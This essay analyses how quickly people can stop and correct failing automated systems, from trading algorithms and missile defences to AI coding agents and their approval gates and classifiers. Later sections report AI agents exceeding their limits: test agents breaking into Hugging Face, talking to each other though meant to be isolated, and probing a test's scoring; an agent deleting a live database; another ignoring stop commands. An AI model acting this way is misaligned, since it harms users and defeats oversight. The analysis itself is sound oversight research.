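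Even a higher limit of $200 million would have stopped SMARS after about 80 seconds at the same average rate. If losses stayed in proportion to the position, Knight would have lost about $14 million, 3% of the actual loss. The lower the limit, the more often it would also stop healthy trading, particularly in an account that collected trades from several sources. On a busy morning, a needless stop would leave customers with unfilled orders.

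Suppose an alarm has probability $p$ of indicating a real failure. Let $H$ be the harm that an immediate stop would prevent if the failure is real, and $C$ the cost of stopping if it isn't. On average, stopping is worthwhile if $pH > (1-p)C$, which means

$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

If a real failure would do 100 times as much harm as a needless stop, the machine should stop once the chance of a failure reaches about 1%. If the two are equally bad, it should stop only when a failure is more likely than not. A five-second market pause does little harm, so it makes sense to trigger one even when a failure is unlikely. For the trading firms, $C$ depended on how many others withdrew. One firm's withdrawal would have done the market little harm, but the harm grew as more firms followed.

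In *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*, CFTC member Chilton called for "deep breath mechanisms" that would briefly halt trading when prices moved too violently. The name suggests that such halts were meant to cause little disruption. Regulators seem to have accepted frequent stops. According to Scharre, price falls trigger a handful of halts on an average day, and on one day in August 2015 they triggered more than 1,000. That number doesn't show how many of the halts were needed.

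People who set thresholds also tend to prepare for a repeat of the last failure. In October 2011, ten months before its collapse, Knight left test data in a live system after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. It then added safeguards to that system and an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised it for not considering whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### Missile defences that fire by default

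In air and missile defence, a pause can be deadly. Scharre reported in 2016 that at least 30 countries, including the United States, had defences with a supervised mode, in which the system fires unless a human stops it. Patriot's automatic mode works this way.

These countries want the mode for saturation attacks, in which so many weapons arrive at once that human operators can't keep up. Suppose ten missiles appear 30 seconds from a ship, and an operator needs five seconds to approve each target. She could approve at most six before the missiles hit, and the last approvals would come too late for an interceptor to reach its target.

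The same argument doesn't justify supervised weapons against every threat. Scharre points out that attackers on foot move so slowly that asking a human to approve each target would add relatively little delay. He also thinks approval would remain practical in many faster engagements if the human only had to authorise targets and the machine did the rest.

Three restrictions limit the damage from a mistake. The systems attack objects, such as missiles and vehicles, and don't target people. This reduces the hazard, although an aircraft that the computer mistakes for a missile may have people in it. The systems also defend ships, bases and vehicles that have a crew on site. The crew has a wired connection to the weapon, so they don't depend on a radio link that could fail.

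The crew can also disable the weapon physically. A stop command sent through software may not work if the software is faulty or an enemy has taken control of it. Knight's staff faced no enemy, but they too spent their time trying to repair a system they could have cut off. A physical switch works even if nobody knows what is wrong, but someone has to decide to use it.

### Can the crew judge in time?

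Scharre argues that supervision keeps most of the speed benefit while leaving someone able to end a series of mistakes. The crew doesn't slow the defence system down when it works correctly, and can shut it off if it starts attacking friendly aircraft. A fully autonomous version would react no faster and would have no one to stop it.

A crew with too little time to approve a launch usually also has too little time to judge whether the target is real and veto the launch if it isn't. Scharre largely concedes this. He compares these defences to fast chess, in which a human with only 30 to 60 seconds to make a move adds nothing to a computer's play and may introduce mistakes. He also accepts that a supervised weapon could attack several wrong targets before the crew reacted.

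The crew's value depends on how many wrong launches remain when it acts. Suppose a faulty defence system launches one interceptor every two seconds, and the crew needs 20 seconds to realise what is happening and cut the power. The system will have launched ten interceptors by then. If the launcher holds 40 and there are enough friendly aircraft in range for it to keep firing, the crew prevents 30 launches, but if it holds eight, the crew prevents none. Scharre gives no figures on how often real crews have shut a system down or how long they took.

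Crews also have a strong reason to hesitate, because switching off a working defence during a real attack could kill everyone on the ship. In the inequality above, $C$ may then be as large as $H$, so a crew would need to think a failure more likely than not before shutting the system down. It would have only seconds to gather evidence.

Scharre notes that regulators can halt stock trading for everyone, while in war "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". An interceptor's strike on an aircraft also can't be reversed the way an exchange can cancel a trade after the market closes.

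Crew members have more time to think when deciding whether to switch on the supervised mode. They can consider how likely a mass attack is, how many friendly aircraft are nearby and whether the mode should stay on after the danger has passed. The Patriot batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles when one of them shot down the F/A-18, and no ballistic missile was coming.

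## How are failures corrected when no human can intervene?

The crew of a missile-defence system can cut its power if it fails. But when nobody can reach a machine during its task, a failure continues until the machine finishes, breaks down, or runs out of fuel or ammunition. People correct the failure afterwards. Scharre accounts for this by counting the damage until either a human takes corrective action or the machine "ceases operation".

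Correcting such a failure takes the rest of the run, plus the time until someone inspects the result, plus the time to repair the machine. Suppose a robot with no radio link sprays weedkiller on a field from 10 pm to 6 am. At 2 am a valve sticks, and the robot starts spraying ten times the intended dose. It finishes at 6 am, the farmer inspects the field at noon, and a mechanic replaces the valve at noon the next day. The correction takes 34 hours, but the robot sprays too much for only the first four.

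The weedkiller can still do harm during the other 30 hours, because it keeps soaking into the soil after the robot has parked. If the farmer inspects the field only once a week, the robot may go out for six more nights with the same fault.

A malfunctioning autonomous weapon that ignores commands can also cause trouble without firing. Scharre compares it to a "mad guard dog". Troops would have to treat the whole area within its reach like a minefield.

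### Four weapons with the same error

Scharre compares control modes by imagining four anti-radar weapons with the same sensor and targeting software. Two, the HARM missile and the Harpy, exist. The other two are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles and return to base, and only one needs human approval for each target. He then supposes that all four mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. The flight times are the ones he gave in 2016.

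| Weapon | Who chooses the target | Time in the air | Wrong targets it could hit | What a human can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | A human, before launch | About 4.5 minutes | One | Further launches |
| Harpy | The weapon, within a wide area | Over 2.5 hours | One | Further launches, but perhaps not attacks by Harpies already in the air |
| Drone that asks for approval | A human, each time | Hours | One for each mistaken approval | Every later attack |
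| Fully autonomous drone | The drone, within a very wide area | 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles | Attacks on later missions |

A rough calculation shows how much the search time matters. If each weapon encountered something it would mistake for an enemy radar once every ten hours on average, and no real radars, a HARM would hit a wrong target in fewer than 1% of flights and a Harpy in about 22%. A fully autonomous drone with four missiles would hit an average of 0.8 wrong targets in eight hours and 2.3 in 24 hours. The real difference would probably be larger, because the HARM also searches a much smaller area and so would encounter false targets less often.

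Doubling the drone's missiles to eight would barely change the damage it does in 24 hours, because it would seldom find more than four false targets in that time. But if false targets were ten times as common, the drone would almost always fire every missile it carried, and doubling the missiles would double the damage. An operator who doesn't know how many false targets are in the area can't tell whether the flight time or the number of missiles will limit the damage.

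The drone that asks for approval would radio its target data to a human, perhaps with an image of the target and its surroundings. Scharre says this needs little bandwidth. The human can prevent a second wrong attack by recognising that the next target is wrong or by learning that the first one was. An image could help with both, because a camera wouldn't repeat an error made by the radar seeker.

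Operators of the two existing weapons can stop launching them after a mistake, but only once they know about it. If a unit launched a Harpy every ten minutes, 15 could be in the air before the first ended its flight.

Before launch, a HARM operator can also take into account that a particular target radar stands in a city, whereas a Harpy operator can judge only whether attacking radars in the area is generally acceptable.

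A reusable drone creates a further problem because a military can send it on patrol during a crisis, before any fighting has begun. If a fully autonomous drone then destroys a real enemy radar, it may start a war that its operators didn't want. This is a failure even though the software identified the target correctly, because the operators didn't intend the attack. This problem doesn't arise with a Harpy, which can't return, so launching it is already a decision to use force.

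### Limits and reviews

If nobody can step in during a task, people can still limit beforehand what the machine can do. The farmer could set a timer that ends the run early, or program a boundary that keeps the robot away from the stream. He could prevent it from refilling itself and keep only a small sum in the account it uses to order supplies. He could also give it a smaller tank. If the tank holds exactly enough for one night at the normal dose and is half full when the valve sticks at 2 am, it runs dry in 24 minutes at ten times the dose, instead of four hours at the normal one.

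The tank limits the damage even though nobody has noticed the fault, which is the main attraction of such limits. Like trading limits, it can also interrupt work that is going properly, such as by leaving part of a field unsprayed on a night when the field needs slightly more weedkiller than usual.

A limit also has to restrict the total, because a program that may spend at most $100 on each purchase can still make a thousand purchases. And something has to enforce the limit. Knight Capital had a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it.

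Baum and Laux call setting limits on a machine's decisions "anticipatory" control. The person who sets the limits judges whether they restrict those decisions enough. Baum and Laux distinguish this from periodic review, such as daily log checks or weekly audits, in which a reviewer judges whether past decisions were acceptable and corrects the machine's later behaviour, for example by changing its settings or retraining it.

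A slow review can still prevent harm if it comes before the output takes effect, and Baum and Laux class such a review with live supervision. For example, a clerk who checks the week's invoices on Friday, before the company sends them, can correct that week's mistakes. If the company sends each invoice as soon as the machine writes it, the Friday check can prevent only the next week's mistakes.

Limits and reviews also depend on each other. Baum and Laux count a limit as a form of control only if people can revise it after seeing how the machine behaves; otherwise, they treat it as part of the machine's design. Limits also reduce how much a failure can cost between reviews. Suppose a purchasing program may spend $500 a day, and a manager reviews it once a week. Starting on a random day, the program wastes its whole allowance every day. If the manager is certain to notice at the next review,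 the program wastes between one and seven days' allowance, so the average loss is $2,000 and the maximum is $3,500. If she has only a 50% chance of noticing at each review, the average loss rises to $5,500. Halving the daily limit would halve the average loss in both cases.

Baum and Laux suggest that limits may remain workable for AI agents that act too fast, or on too large a scale, for people to check. This seems plausible, but their paper is conceptual and they don't test the idea. They also assume that people can foresee which limits they will need.

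### When the link fails

A supervised machine that loses its communication link becomes fully autonomous unless its designers have programmed it to do something else. Scharre describes three ways uncrewed military vehicles could respond.

| Response to a lost link | What the vehicle may attack | How it may defend itself |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Only targets that humans have already authorised | By jamming or other non-lethal means |
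| Fail-dangerous | Only targets that humans have already authorised | With limited, proportional lethal force |
| Fail-deadly | Targets that it finds itself | With lethal force |

A "fail-safe" vehicle may still attack after losing contact with its operators. If they authorised the wrong building, or civilians moved in after the link failed, nobody could call off the strike. Scharre uses the term more strictly for supervised air and missile defences, where a fail-safe system stops firing altogether when it loses contact.

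The choice also affects what an enemy gains by jamming the link. Jamming partly disarms a fail-safe vehicle, but it leaves a fail-deadly one armed and without a supervisor, so any failure lasts longer. Scharre accepts that fail-deadly operation may sometimes be less risky for friendly forces overall, but he wants militaries to weigh this against the potential for accidents and hacking.

He is not convinced that weapons need to attack new targets without any human contact. Jam-resistant radios have limited range and bandwidth, but they could still carry approval requests to a person in a nearby vehicle. He also thinks that deliberately cutting the link to keep hackers out would usually do more harm than good, because an enemy could still introduce malware during maintenance, and the weapon's owners would have given up any chance of retaking control.

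Civilian machines also need a response to a lost link, and stopping isn't always possible. A car can brake, but a spacecraft that shuts down completely may freeze or run out of power. Spacecraft therefore usually have a "safe mode", in which they turn their solar panels towards the Sun, keep only essential systems running and wait for instructions.

### NEAR's 27 hours of silence

Distance can rule out live correction even when the radio link works. On 20 December 1998, the NASA spacecraft NEAR (Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous) was due to fire its main engine for 15 minutes to begin catching up with the asteroid Eros. Its radio signals took 20 minutes and 42 seconds to reach Earth, so the earliest possible reply to any signal would arrive 41 minutes and 24 seconds after NEAR sent it. These figures come from the NEAR Anomaly Review Board's *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998*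 (1999), except for the reply time, which is twice the signal time.

| Time after the engine shut down | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The engine shuts down a fraction of a second after igniting |
| 37 seconds | The spacecraft's signal cuts out |
| 20 min 42 s | News of the shutdown reaches Earth |
| 37 min 52 s | The first of 15 long periods of thruster firing begins |
| 41 min 24 s | The earliest that a command sent in reply could arrive |
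| 59 min | Power runs low, and the spacecraft switches off its data recorders |
| About 8.5 hours | The last period of thruster firing |
| About 27 hours | Controllers pick up the signal again |

The trouble began when NEAR's software automatically shut down the engine. Engineers had set it to do so if sideways acceleration exceeded 0.10 metres per second squared, but the normal jolt of ignition probably exceeded 0.15. The team had prepared a second attempt for the next day, so the unnecessary shutdown might have done little harm on its own.

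But the list of commands that NEAR ran after the shutdown was missing the one that should have switched steering from the thrusters to the reaction wheels, which turn a spacecraft without using fuel. NEAR overshot as it tried to face the Sun, and later began to tumble.

Even an instant reply from Earth would have arrived after the first long firing had begun. Controllers also had only 37 seconds of data, which were already more than 20 minutes old. NEAR eventually put itself into safe mode. According to NASA's *NEAR Rendezvous Burn Aborted* (1998), controllers assumed it had done so and were still trying to make contact at 5:20 the next afternoon.

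NEAR's designers had foreseen that it might waste fuel in this way, so they included a rule that switched control to a backup computer if the thrusters fired for too long. The rule did this at 300-second intervals, but the designers had limited it to five switches. Over the seven hours after the fifth switch, there were eight more periods of firing, the longest lasting over 1,000 seconds. The NEAR Anomaly Review Board thinks most of the 29 kg of lost fuel was probably used during this time.

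A cap on total fuel use would have prevented much of the loss, but it might have destroyed the spacecraft. NEAR had to stop tumbling to keep its solar panels facing the Sun, and without sunlight its battery would have run flat. A limit is safest when the machine can remain idle after reaching it, as the spraying robot can but NEAR could not.

The failure lasted about eight and a half hours, and more than another 18 hours passed before anyone could inspect the result. The team found the cause of the shutdown within two days and fired the engine successfully on 3 January, two weeks after the first attempt. By then Eros had overtaken the spacecraft. The new course would bring NEAR to the asteroid 13 months late, with enough fuel for its mission but little or none to spare.

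Investigating a failure afterwards also depends on what the machine has recorded. The NEAR spacecraft erased its detailed data when it switched off its recorders to save power. Investigators spent about six weeks reconstructing the timeline from fragments in the computers' memories and ran 128 simulations, but they never fully explained why the recovery took so long.

The missing command was much easier to find. Nobody had simulated an aborted burn with the actual commands beforehand. When investigators did so afterwards, every simulation showed that the command was missing and that the result was disastrous. The NEAR Anomaly Review Board thinks that without this error, NEAR could probably have used one of its backup attempts and reached Eros on schedule. When people can't correct a machine during its task, they need to test what it does after an automatic stop as carefully as the task itself.

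Some failures are over before a signal can reach Earth. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, the computer on the Schiaparelli Mars lander calculated that the lander was below ground when it was about 3.7 km up. The computer fired the thrusters for three seconds instead of 30, and the lander hit the ground at an estimated 540 km/h. The fall must have taken less than a minute, while a radio signal from Mars takes at least three minutes to reach Earth.

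In other cases, engineers choose not to watch. NASA's *Contour Mishap Investigation* describes a comet probe that fired its rocket motor in August 2002 to leave Earth orbit. The mission's designers had arranged no telemetry (data sent back by radio) during the burn. The probe was supposed to make contact afterwards but never did. The next day, observers saw what appeared to be three objects near its expected position. Telemetry would have given investigators a better record of what went wrong, though it might not have saved the probe.

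### Why copies fail together

NEAR carried two of each of its computers, but five switches between computers did not fix the problem. The NEAR Anomaly Review Board found no evidence of a hardware fault. A spare is useful when a part breaks, but an identical spare will usually repeat a mistake in the software or its settings.

The same applies to a fleet of identical weapons, so Scharre argues that militaries should add up the damage potential of every copy in operation at once. He gives the example of eight F-22 fighters that suffered a total computer failure when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The Air Force nearly lost them. Everyone knew that the date line existed, but testing hadn't revealed its effect on the software.

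An enemy who found a pattern that fooled one weapon could use it against every weapon with the same neural network. Scharre cites a study in which neural networks classified images that looked like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence.

Backup systems can also fail together because they share a location. In 2011, tsunami waves more than 40 feet high crossed the 30-foot flood walls at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and disabled 12 of its 13 backup generators, which stood on low ground. More generators in the same place would have added little protection.

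Humans make mistakes too, but Scharre thinks it "extremely unlikely" that thousands of people across a battlefield would make the same one in the same way. Different people often reach different conclusions in the same situation, so one person's error is less likely to spread to the whole force.

A shared flaw can make a catastrophe far more likely without changing the average number of failures. Suppose a military sends out 100 drones, each carrying four missiles and having a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, an average of one drone fails, and the chance that ten or more fail is less than one in a million. If a single flaw affects them all, there is a 99% chance that none fails and a 1% chance that all 100 do, firing 400 missiles at wrong targets. The average is still one failure, so testing individual drones to measure how often they fail would not distinguish between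 the two fleets.

People act more like identical programs when they share the same training, rules and displays. The Army had taught Patriot crews to trust their software, and many of them might therefore have accepted the same false target. But a person can still depart from the training, as Petrov did in 1983, while identical programs given the same inputs will normally make the same choice.

One advantage of identical software is that a single correction can fix every copy, but the correction has to reach them in time. If all 100 drones leave together on 24-hour missions without a link, nobody can correct the others after the first one fails. Sending ten first and inspecting the results would limit a shared failure to those ten, but only if they meet the conditions that trigger it. For example, a trial flight that stayed on one side of the date line would not have revealed the F-22's software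 fault.

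## How long does it take to stop and correct an AI agent?

Most AI agents run on computers that someone can reach, whereas nobody can call back a drone flying without a radio link. How quickly that person corrects a failure depends on the agent's settings, whether the person is watching and what the agent has already changed. AI agents seem to have no equivalent of the 129 driving experiments, so estimates of the delay have to draw on developers' usage data, collections of incidents and a few cases with known dates.

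### Three modes in one coding agent

Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software by editing files and running commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it needed the user's approval at each step by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it asked before running a command or changing a file. If the user was away, the agent waited until they came back and answered. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents this as a drawback because users can't start a large task and walk away.

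Users can also turn off the agent's requests for approval. In this mode, called supervised operation, the agent keeps working while the user watches its commands appear and can interrupt it. If the user goes to lunch, the operation becomes fully autonomous, even though no setting has changed. An agent that works overnight on a company's server with nobody watching is also fully autonomous.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its paid plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. In auto mode, a program called a classifier checks each action before it runs and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. This resembles an approval gate that doesn't require a human's approval. The agent keeps working even if the user falls asleep, so auto mode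 is supervised only while the user is watching and is otherwise fully autonomous.

After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. A single session can therefore start out supervised, become fully autonomous when the user goes to bed, and stop overnight to wait for approval.

### What approval rates show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval.

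The share of bad actions that reviewers catch is a more useful figure than their approval rate, and the easiest way to measure it is to plant some bad actions deliberately. An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that people approve without reading, because most commands are routine. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who objected to nothing else would approve 99.9%. Users may also reject a plan that contains no mistake because they prefer another approach.

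In an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid professional testers, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. A research vendor recorded whether each tester approved the command, which did not run even if approved. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. They refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

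| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. By the earlier formula for an approval gate, a reviewer who catches 17% of wrong actions lets through an average of about five before shutting the agent down at the first catch, and one who catches 5% lets through 19. These averages are only illustrative. Each tester saw just one dangerous command, so we can't tell from the experiment whether those who missed it would have caught a second.

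The testers also added little to the classifier. They refused only six of the 116 commands it let through, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands it blocked. Using both checks would therefore have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. Commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

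Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't risking their own projects. Programmers may be more careful with their own files, or less careful when they aren't being evaluated. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant requests for approval don't lead to safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because a model graded the sessions, users may have chosen different modes for different work, and percentages from flagged sessions don't show how common harm is in ordinary use.

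The 97% figure covers only actions that the user was asked to approve. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, almost half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written rules that approve some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. The agent takes the actions these rules cover without asking, even if the user still thinks of it as an agent that asks first.

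### How often users interrupt

Interrupting an agent is a form of correction in supervised operation. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how often Claude Code users interrupt it and how often they let all its actions be approved automatically.

| | Newer users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
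| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic interprets the data to mean that experienced users approve fewer individual actions but watch more actively and step in when something goes wrong. That's plausible, but other explanations are possible. A user who reviews each action can correct the agent by refusing a request, which doesn't count as an interruption. Once she stops reviewing actions, she can correct the agent during the turn only by interrupting it, so interruptions could rise even if she pays less attention than before. The 91% of turns without an interruption include some that went well and some that nobody watched.

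Many interruptions aren't responses to a failure. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical information or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Claude, the model behind the agent, classified the reasons, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the underlying data by hand.

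These figures don't measure the time from a mistake to an interruption, but the length of a turn gives a rough idea of how long a failure could run if nobody interrupted, because control normally returns to the user at the end. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a failure that began at a random point in it would run for about 22 seconds on average. But the length exceeded by one turn in 1,000 rose from less than 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to more than 45 minutes by January 2026. A failure in a 45-minute turn would run for more than 22 minutes on average, and longer if the user didn't recognise the problem in the results.

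A rare long turn can contribute a large share of the total delay in correcting failures because it leaves a long gap in supervision. Suppose 999 turns last 45 seconds each and one lasts 45 minutes. The long turn takes up nearly 6% of the agent's working time, so if failures begin at random moments, about 6% of them would begin during that turn.

The agent can also shorten the delay by stopping to ask. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Asking also helps only when the agent detects its own uncertainty, which it won't do if it has confidently misunderstood the task.

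### When should a supervisor step in?

A supervisor has to recognise a failure before interrupting it, and two careful people may disagree about whether it has begun. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) asked three trained annotators to read the record of an AI agent fixing a bug in astropy, a software library for astronomers. The agent took 56 actions and got stuck for a while but solved the problem. For each action, the annotators marked whether they would make the agent pause, reflect on its approach or clarify what it was confused about. They used the same written instructions and did not see one another's answers.

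The three annotators flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions. No action was flagged by all three, and only six were flagged by two. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.047. One pair agreed fairly well, while another agreed less than expected by chance. Even when two annotators flagged the same action, they often disagreed about what the agent should do.

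The three people flagged no action in common. They used so few flags that random flagging would produce only 0.23 shared actions on average, so zero is the most likely result by chance. But if they had agreed closely, they would still have shared several.

Supervisors also don't need to agree on the exact action at which to stop an agent. If one person would stop it at action 33 and another at action 34, the delay is nearly the same. Modgil reports that people and automatic detectors broadly agreed on a difficult stretch between about actions 29 and 50, but that range is much wider than a one-action difference. Nothing disastrous happened in the run, and people might agree much better about when to interrupt an agent that had started deleting the wrong files.

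Replacing the human supervisor with a language model did not solve the problem. A small model never asked for an intervention, and Claude flagged six actions for reflection in one test and 13 in another with the same settings. Three people and one run are too few to show how much supervisors differ in general, but the results do show a problem with giving any single figure for the time to corrective action. That time is measured from the start of the failure, and people may place the start 20 actions apart when a task goes wrong slowly.

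### What incident collections can show

Incident databases cover far more cases, but they aren't a random sample of failures. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* used two public databases with 3,754 records. The researchers searched them for incidents involving agents, then removed duplicates and cases that didn't fit their definition, which left 695. Two researchers sorted these into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could belong to several. When both coded the same 139 incidents independently, they agreed well. They also checked 280 of the records that their search hadn't returned and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 relevant incidents, roughly a quarter of the total.

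In 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it. Of these, 54 involved high autonomy, meaning that the agent took the lead between human contributions. Such incidents made up 22% of the high-autonomy group and just over 1% of the rest. Failed attempts to intervene were spread more evenly, at 7% of the high-autonomy group and just under 6% of the rest. The researchers draw no conclusions from such differences because the counts reflect what people reported. The high-autonomy group also mixes the three control modes, since some users approved a plan beforehand, some watched the agent and some saw only a summary afterwards.

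*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined whether anyone or anything had stopped the AI system in each of 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, one of the two databases behind the taxonomy. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex coded each incident independently. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, resolved their disagreements under rules fixed beforehand and decided the cases involving agents or physical harm himself. After he removed incidents in which AI was incidental, 1,213 remained, and about 80% of them involved no stop.

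| Type of system | Incidents | Share in which the system was stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic | 883 | 17.6% |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 22.9% |
| Agentic | 120 | 31.7% |

A stop rate measures how often people stop a system, not how long they take, so it doesn't show that agents are the easiest systems to stop. A system that people always stop, but only after a month, has a stop rate of 100%. It could do far more damage than a system with a rate of 50% that people stop within a second in half of all cases.

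Some of the stops Perez counts came only after people had died. They include Uber's suspension of its test programme after the crash in Tempe killed a pedestrian, and the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX after two fatal crashes. Yet his rules exclude withdrawals made after the harm is complete, and he counts no stop for a shopping mall that withdrew its security robots within days of one hitting a child. Uber's case looks similar, which suggests that stops were hard to classify. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance because most incidents have no stop.

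Automatic cutoffs inside the system accounted for only 32 of the 241 stops. Companies, infrastructure providers, regulators or courts made the rest. The stop rate counts a court order and an automatic cutoff equally, even if the order takes years and the cutoff a fraction of a second.

The agentic group also provides little evidence about software agents, because it includes self-driving cars and robots, and 81 of its 120 incidents involved physical harm. Perez warns that the models agreed less often on a system's autonomy than on what stopped it.

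The stop rate in the database could be too high or too low, because some failures are more likely to be recorded than others. Suppose AI agents fail 1,000 times. Users notice 900 of the failures early and stop them before they do any harm, so nobody reports them. The other 100 do harm and enter the database, and someone later stops the agent in 32 of those. The database would show a stop rate of 32%, although people stopped 93% of the failures, most of them quickly. The database does accept near misses, but a failure that someone stops before it does harm is unlikely to make the news.

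But a public stop can itself attract attention. One entry in the database is titled "California Regulator Suspended Pony.ai's Driverless Testing Permit". If regulators suspend self-driving cars more publicly than companies withdraw faulty office software, incidents that involved a stop will be overrepresented among agentic systems. Differences in reporting could then explain part of the rise from 17.6% to 31.7%.

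### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities internally, with reduced safeguards. The dates of the attack, Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's discovery come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, and the dates of the later publications come from Perez.

| Date | Stage | Event |
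|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Start | The agents carry out the attack |
| By 16 July | Detection and first stop | Hugging Face detects and stops the intrusion without knowing its source |
| 16 July | Notification | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 20 July | Source found | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 21 July | Notification | OpenAI publishes its first account |
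| 26 August | Investigation | OpenAI and outside investigators publish detailed reports |

The incident has at least two stopping times. Hugging Face ended the intrusion within five days, but it could act only on its own systems. OpenAI didn't move to contain the agents until nine days after the attack began. An agent that is still running after one victim has shut it out may be able to do harm elsewhere. Neither time marks the end of repairs at Hugging Face, so the full recovery time remains unclear.

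During the attack, the agents were fully autonomous in Scharre's practical sense. OpenAI could have switched them off, and some of its staff may have been watching the test, but nobody there recognised the attack in time to stop it. The first people to act worked at another company and had no control over the agents.

The first public account described a single system that had strayed while pursuing its test objective. Later investigations by OpenAI and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had been communicating with each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The correction therefore had to reach hundreds of agents, and stopping only the most visible one might have left the others running.

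The outside investigators concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal its answers. They reached this conclusion 37 days after OpenAI had found the source.

### A stop in hours, a restart in weeks

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its most capable model, with classifiers that diverted sensitive requests to a weaker model. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, citing a demonstrated way to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. But it couldn't sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

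According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. It did so within three days of the release. The company then trained a classifier to block the bypass and restored access in stages. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, almost three weeks after it was taken down.

The two sides disputed whether the evidence justified switching the models off, not whether Anthropic could do it. The stop was far broader than the order required. An agent built on one of these models would also have lost access to the model, even if the agent had done nothing wrong. Switching off a shared model can stop many agents at once, but it may also interrupt useful work halfway through.

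This case can't be compared directly with Hugging Face's response because it involved stopping a service rather than interrupting an agent caught doing something harmful. It does show that being able to stop a system quickly gives little indication of how long it will take to bring back a corrected version.

### When a stop comes too late or doesn't work

Other incidents were over before anyone could have acted. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes a 2026 case in which a coding agent doing a routine task for the company PocketOS deleted its live database and every volume-level backup in about nine seconds. That is more than three times the average take-over time for drivers, but a driver usually knows at once that an obstacle is dangerous. A programmer watching the screen would have had to notice one command among many, understand that it referred to the live database and interrupt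 it before the deletion finished, so supervision offered little protection.

An agent can also keep running after it receives a stop command. In another 2026 case, an agent called OpenClaw started deleting e-mails from the inbox of a director of AI alignment at Meta. She repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but it kept going, and she had to get to her computer to end the program. By then, it had permanently deleted more than 200 messages.

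This was supervised operation, because she was watching and could still end the program. She noticed the failure almost immediately, so a faster alert would have saved very little. Nearly all of the delay came after she decided to intervene. A stop control on her phone that shut down the program directly, instead of sending the agent another instruction, might have saved most of the messages.

According to the taxonomy, an agent weighs an instruction typed into a conversation against its other instructions, while a control outside the agent, such as a command that ends its program or removes its access, doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Air-defence crews have a similar reason to want a physical switch that works even when the software fails.

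### What remains after an agent stops

Halting an agent prevents it from choosing new actions, but may not cancel those it has already started. For example, it may have launched a program that keeps running after the halt, scheduled a payment, or handed part of the job to another agent. To stop the whole activity, someone has to find and cancel each one.

One Australian telecommunications company had this problem long before today's agents. Its automated fault-handling system kept sending technicians to places where nobody needed them, even while staff tried to stop it. Shutting the system down would not have brought back the technicians already on the road, who would each have needed a separate message.

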